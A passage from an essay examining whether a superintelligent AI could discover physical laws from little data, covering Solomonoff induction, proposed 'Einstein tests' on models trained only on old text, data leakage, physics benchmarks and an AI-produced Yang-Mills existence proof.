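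A better reasoner would also have been less certain. Someone who gave Eddington's count of 136 a probability of 1 per cent, and spread the rest over other theories, would have had to change their views almost not at all when it failed. Good calibration, which means that things given a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time, would have prevented most of the embarrassments in rationalist physics. But a reasoner that gives ten theories a 10 per cent chance each may be perfectly calibrated and still not know which one to use.

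The last premise, that a superintelligence would lack data too, is false of any system people are likely to build, because it would start with the whole scientific record. The formal theory allows for this. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* describes giving the predictor everything already known as an extra input, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if it has a short description given that knowledge. titotal also says that a real system would be nowhere near as constrained as one with two frames. Such a system may find laws that people have missed, and researchers have begun to test whether existing AI systems can. Success would not show that physics follows from very little data, because the system would have drawn on centuries of observation.

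Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful claim in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can replace many experiments. A good reasoner may notice that old data contain the answer, find a faster test, or run many rough tests at once. It may also build a device that works whichever theory is true. For example, they say the GPS satellites carried one clock program that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

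With this last strategy, a builder depends less on knowing which theory is right. But it works only if the right theory is among those the builder prepared for and the alternatives are few enough to fit into one device. String theory allows so many possible worlds that nobody could prepare for them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, and that the wait didn't delay any real progress because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. Eight years before the 1919 eclipse was 1911, but Einstein did not have the right equations until November 1915, so careful thinkers could have trusted the theory before the eclipse, but not for most of those eight years.

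The argument from history still supports a narrower point about choosing between theories. In every success, measurements separated the right theory from consistent rivals. Planetary motions supported Newton's gravity over vortices, Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight supported Einstein's theory over Nordström's, and atomic spectra supported Dirac's equation over the Klein-Gordon equation. Some of these measurements were older than the theories they supported, so a better reasoner could have used them sooner, but it would still have needed them.

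Solomonoff induction relies on simplicity when the data don't decide between theories, and history also gives some evidence that simplicity can mislead. Euclid's geometry, Nordström's gravity and the simplest SU(5) theory were all simpler, by most standards, than what physicists later found or still consider possible. Solomonoff induction looks for the shortest program that reproduces all the data, so it would soon drop a simple theory that failed a test, but only after someone had done the test.

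Proton decay is an open question that a superintelligence might be unable to settle by reasoning alone. Suppose it read everything physicists have published and found two good theories, one in which protons last 10³⁵ years on average and another in which they last 10³⁶. The water in the Super-Kamiokande detector would produce about one decay every 11 years under the first theory and one every 110 years under the second. A superintelligence could design a larger or more sensitive detector, but it would still have to build the detector and wait for decays.

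## Tests of AI systems on discoveries later than their training data

Superintelligence is still hypothetical, but researchers can test how well existing AI systems discover physics. Modern language models are trained on thousands of accounts of relativity, so a model that produces Einstein's equations may only be reproducing its training data. To test whether a model could discover the equations, researchers need one trained only on text written before Einstein published them.

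### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his plan "to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911". The testers would see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis offered this as a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

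The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle of equivalence, and had calculated that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single spacetime, and Riemann's geometry was more than fifty years old. The model would still have to describe gravity with the metric tensor and find the right equations for it, which took Einstein about four years. But the principle of equivalence, which is central to general relativity, was already in print, whereas a model with a 1906 cut-off would have to find that principle too.

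A more detailed protocol from May 2026 adds rules about what help the system gets:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure for inspection.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the clues that later turned out to matter.
4. The system may ask for experimental results, and the testers supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If the apparatus of the time was not good enough, the system may design its own experiment, and the testers carry it out.
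5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth rule lets the system observe as well as reason. Testers could count its requests to learn how much observation it needed, which a pass or fail result would not show. Pass or fail grading is also a harsh way to judge a theory of gravity, because it would fail a system that proposed Nordström's theory, which Einstein still took seriously in 1914.

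### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to this with a model of about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained only on text from before 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla gave the model descriptions of effects that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed elevator, who cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

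One of the model's outputs suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect. Most of its other attempts failed. They imitated the language of old physics books but did not seem to reflect an understanding of how the effects were related.

Even the model's best answer is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and the old books the model was trained on could have included that idea. The elevator story also contains the principle of equivalence, so Hla had given the model the most original idea in general relativity.

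Modern knowledge may also have reached the model through its training to follow instructions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Hla's model that had learned this skill from answers written by a modern language model. Because the modern model had learned about light quanta, its answers could have contained hints of them that no one noticed.

Text from after the cutoff date can get into a model's training data, a problem researchers call leakage. Scanned books often carry the wrong date, and modern libraries and publishers add notes to old books. Nick Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on text from before 1931, but it correctly named the American president of 1936. According to 张, Talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

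Luo and colleagues tried to prevent leakage in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the training text. When they trained the model to answer questions, they allowed only answers made up of words from a passage written before the cut-off and common words such as "the". The model could still describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to long-running series that the library had dated by their first volume, so the training text included volumes published after the cut-off.

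When asked about 1,168 events after 1913, one version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about only 0.6 per cent of them. But by the same standard it was correct on only 20 per cent of the events before 1913, so it had failed to retain most of its training text. The low figure for later events therefore doesn't prove that the text contained no later material. In an Einstein test, a single stray paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the result.

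Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most of the questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
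| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

On the harder questions, Hla's model did no better than guessing. The modern wording of such tests explains part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Qwen3-4B was still well ahead, although it is smaller than TypewriterLM.

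A model that struggles with school science was unlikely to discover general relativity, so Hla's result is almost no evidence about what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Those models can't be given the same test because their training data includes general relativity. Developers can't easily build an equally strong model with an early cut-off, because modern models are trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). TypewriterLM's training text contains 54 billion, and the amount of text written before 1913 is fixed.

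The surviving text is also a poor sample of what physicists knew. TypewriterLM's training text was all in English, and 98 per cent of it came from books in Harvard's libraries. Einstein, Minkowski and Eötvös published mainly in German, so such a training set would have lacked most of the papers that general relativity built on.

### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that the problem goes deeper than a lack of text. His argument follows a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those against experience. Zahavy thinks that language models can generalise from data and are quickly learning to deduce, but cannot make the jump. He gives three reasons:

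- A system that learns by reducing its errors had almost none to reduce in 1907. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and an unseen planet could explain Mercury's orbit. A system looking for the most economical description might add the planet and keep flat space.
- Deduction works out what axioms imply but cannot supply new ones.
- Einstein found the principle of equivalence by imagining what a person falling from a roof would feel. A language model has only read about falling.

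Zahavy suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds, in which a system could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

His first point is sound, and it also counts against the idea that a webcam video would lead a reasoner to relativity. But he thinks a language model could notice that Maxwell's theory conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, and could find mistaken assumptions by leaving out different ones in turn. If he is right, a strong enough model might pass Hassabis's test without making the jump, because the principle of equivalence was already in print by 1911.

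Zahavy's third reason is the weakest. Books had reported for centuries that all bodies fall alike. A model could, without feeling anything, list many candidate principles suggested by such facts, work out what each implies, and discard those that contradict known measurements. Choosing which candidates deserve years of work would be hard, but Zahavy doesn't show that a language model couldn't do it.

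A simulated elevator might not help much either. Objects in it fall at the same rate only if programmers wrote the simulation that way or trained it on videos of real falling objects. An AI could rediscover the equivalence principle there, but it could not learn a law that was in neither the code nor the videos.

Some evidence since January also counts against a strict version of Zahavy's view. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the journal *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions and had not relied on brute force. He added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. But Einstein also took his geometry from existing work, so combining old ideas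 doesn't rule out an important discovery.

### Calculations and a proof about the strong force

AI systems have improved fastest at the deductive part of physics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested them on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the literature and write programs but got no hints from people. It answered 49 of the 50 correctly, for an average of less than three dollars per problem. Several of its answers first looked wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

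Older tests made AI systems look much worse at physics than they were. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers marked wrong on six widely used tests and found real physics errors in only 12. The rest were marked wrong because of faults in the tests, which had ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. After the researchers corrected the questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as high as 94 per cent.

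These results support Zahavy's prediction about deduction but do not test the jump. In *TheoPhysEval*, an expert had already picked the theory and found a question with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* also discusses why systems that calculate so well have not yet led any breakthrough in theoretical physics.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues propose that AI still lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent guiding principles. They sort discoveries into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They list AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark under the third. They also point out that developers have recently concentrated on systems that predict well, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The lack of examples in the third category may therefore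 partly reflect what people have asked AI to do.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its AI that pure quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in four dimensions. A computer had checked every step. Yang-Mills theories describe forces whose carriers act on each other, as the carriers of the strong force do. "Pure" means the theory contains these carriers but no quarks.

Physicists had calculated with such theories for decades, usually by approximation or by replacing continuous spacetime with a grid of points. Proving that the theory exists means, roughly, showing that its predictions settle on definite values as the gaps in the grid shrink to zero. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half is to show that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. Kagan-Kans (2026)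 reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that this half was still open in late November.

In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

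A proof that a theory is mathematically sound doesn't show that nature obeys it. Pure Yang-Mills theory describes a world without quarks, and therefore without protons or atoms. The prize problem also covers theories with other numbers of colours, so solving it can't explain why the strong force has three colours. Beltrami's proof about hyperbolic geometry likewise didn't show that space is hyperbolic.

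Physicists know the number of colours from experiments. When electrons and positrons annihilate at moderate energies, they produce quarks a little over twice as often as muons. Three colours give a ratio of 2, plus a small correction, while four colours with the same quark charges would give about 2.7. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026), which covers physicists' debate about what work will remain for humans, stresses that AI's theories will also need experimental tests.

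### Worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can also avoid leakage by using a model that has never read any physics. Mullainathan and colleagues gave such a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something from the data but produced a different law of gravity for each system, each with its own errors. A model can therefore fit its data without finding the one law behind them, and Solomonoff's guarantee about prediction does not rule this out.

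The model's failure may be due more to its design than to any general limit on AI. Shalyt and colleagues note that earlier programs, built to search for explicit formulas, had recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Those programs had an easier task in one respect, because people had chosen which quantities to give them.

Another approach is to test AI systems on invented laws. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) describes tests in which an AI system called Albert explores virtual worlds with hidden rules. In each world it has three to six instruments, some for measuring and some for changing things, and it must submit its best theory within 24 hours. ARIA cautions that this tests how a system searches for a theory under controlled conditions, not whether it can make discoveries in a real laboratory.

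Invented worlds are useful for testing how few observations a reasoner needs, because the designers know the true law, no book contains it, and every measurement can be counted. But the designers are human and probably choose rules that resemble known physics. A system that found the rules after very few measurements might have succeeded because it had read so much human physics, and the same guesses might fail in a world that no human had designed.
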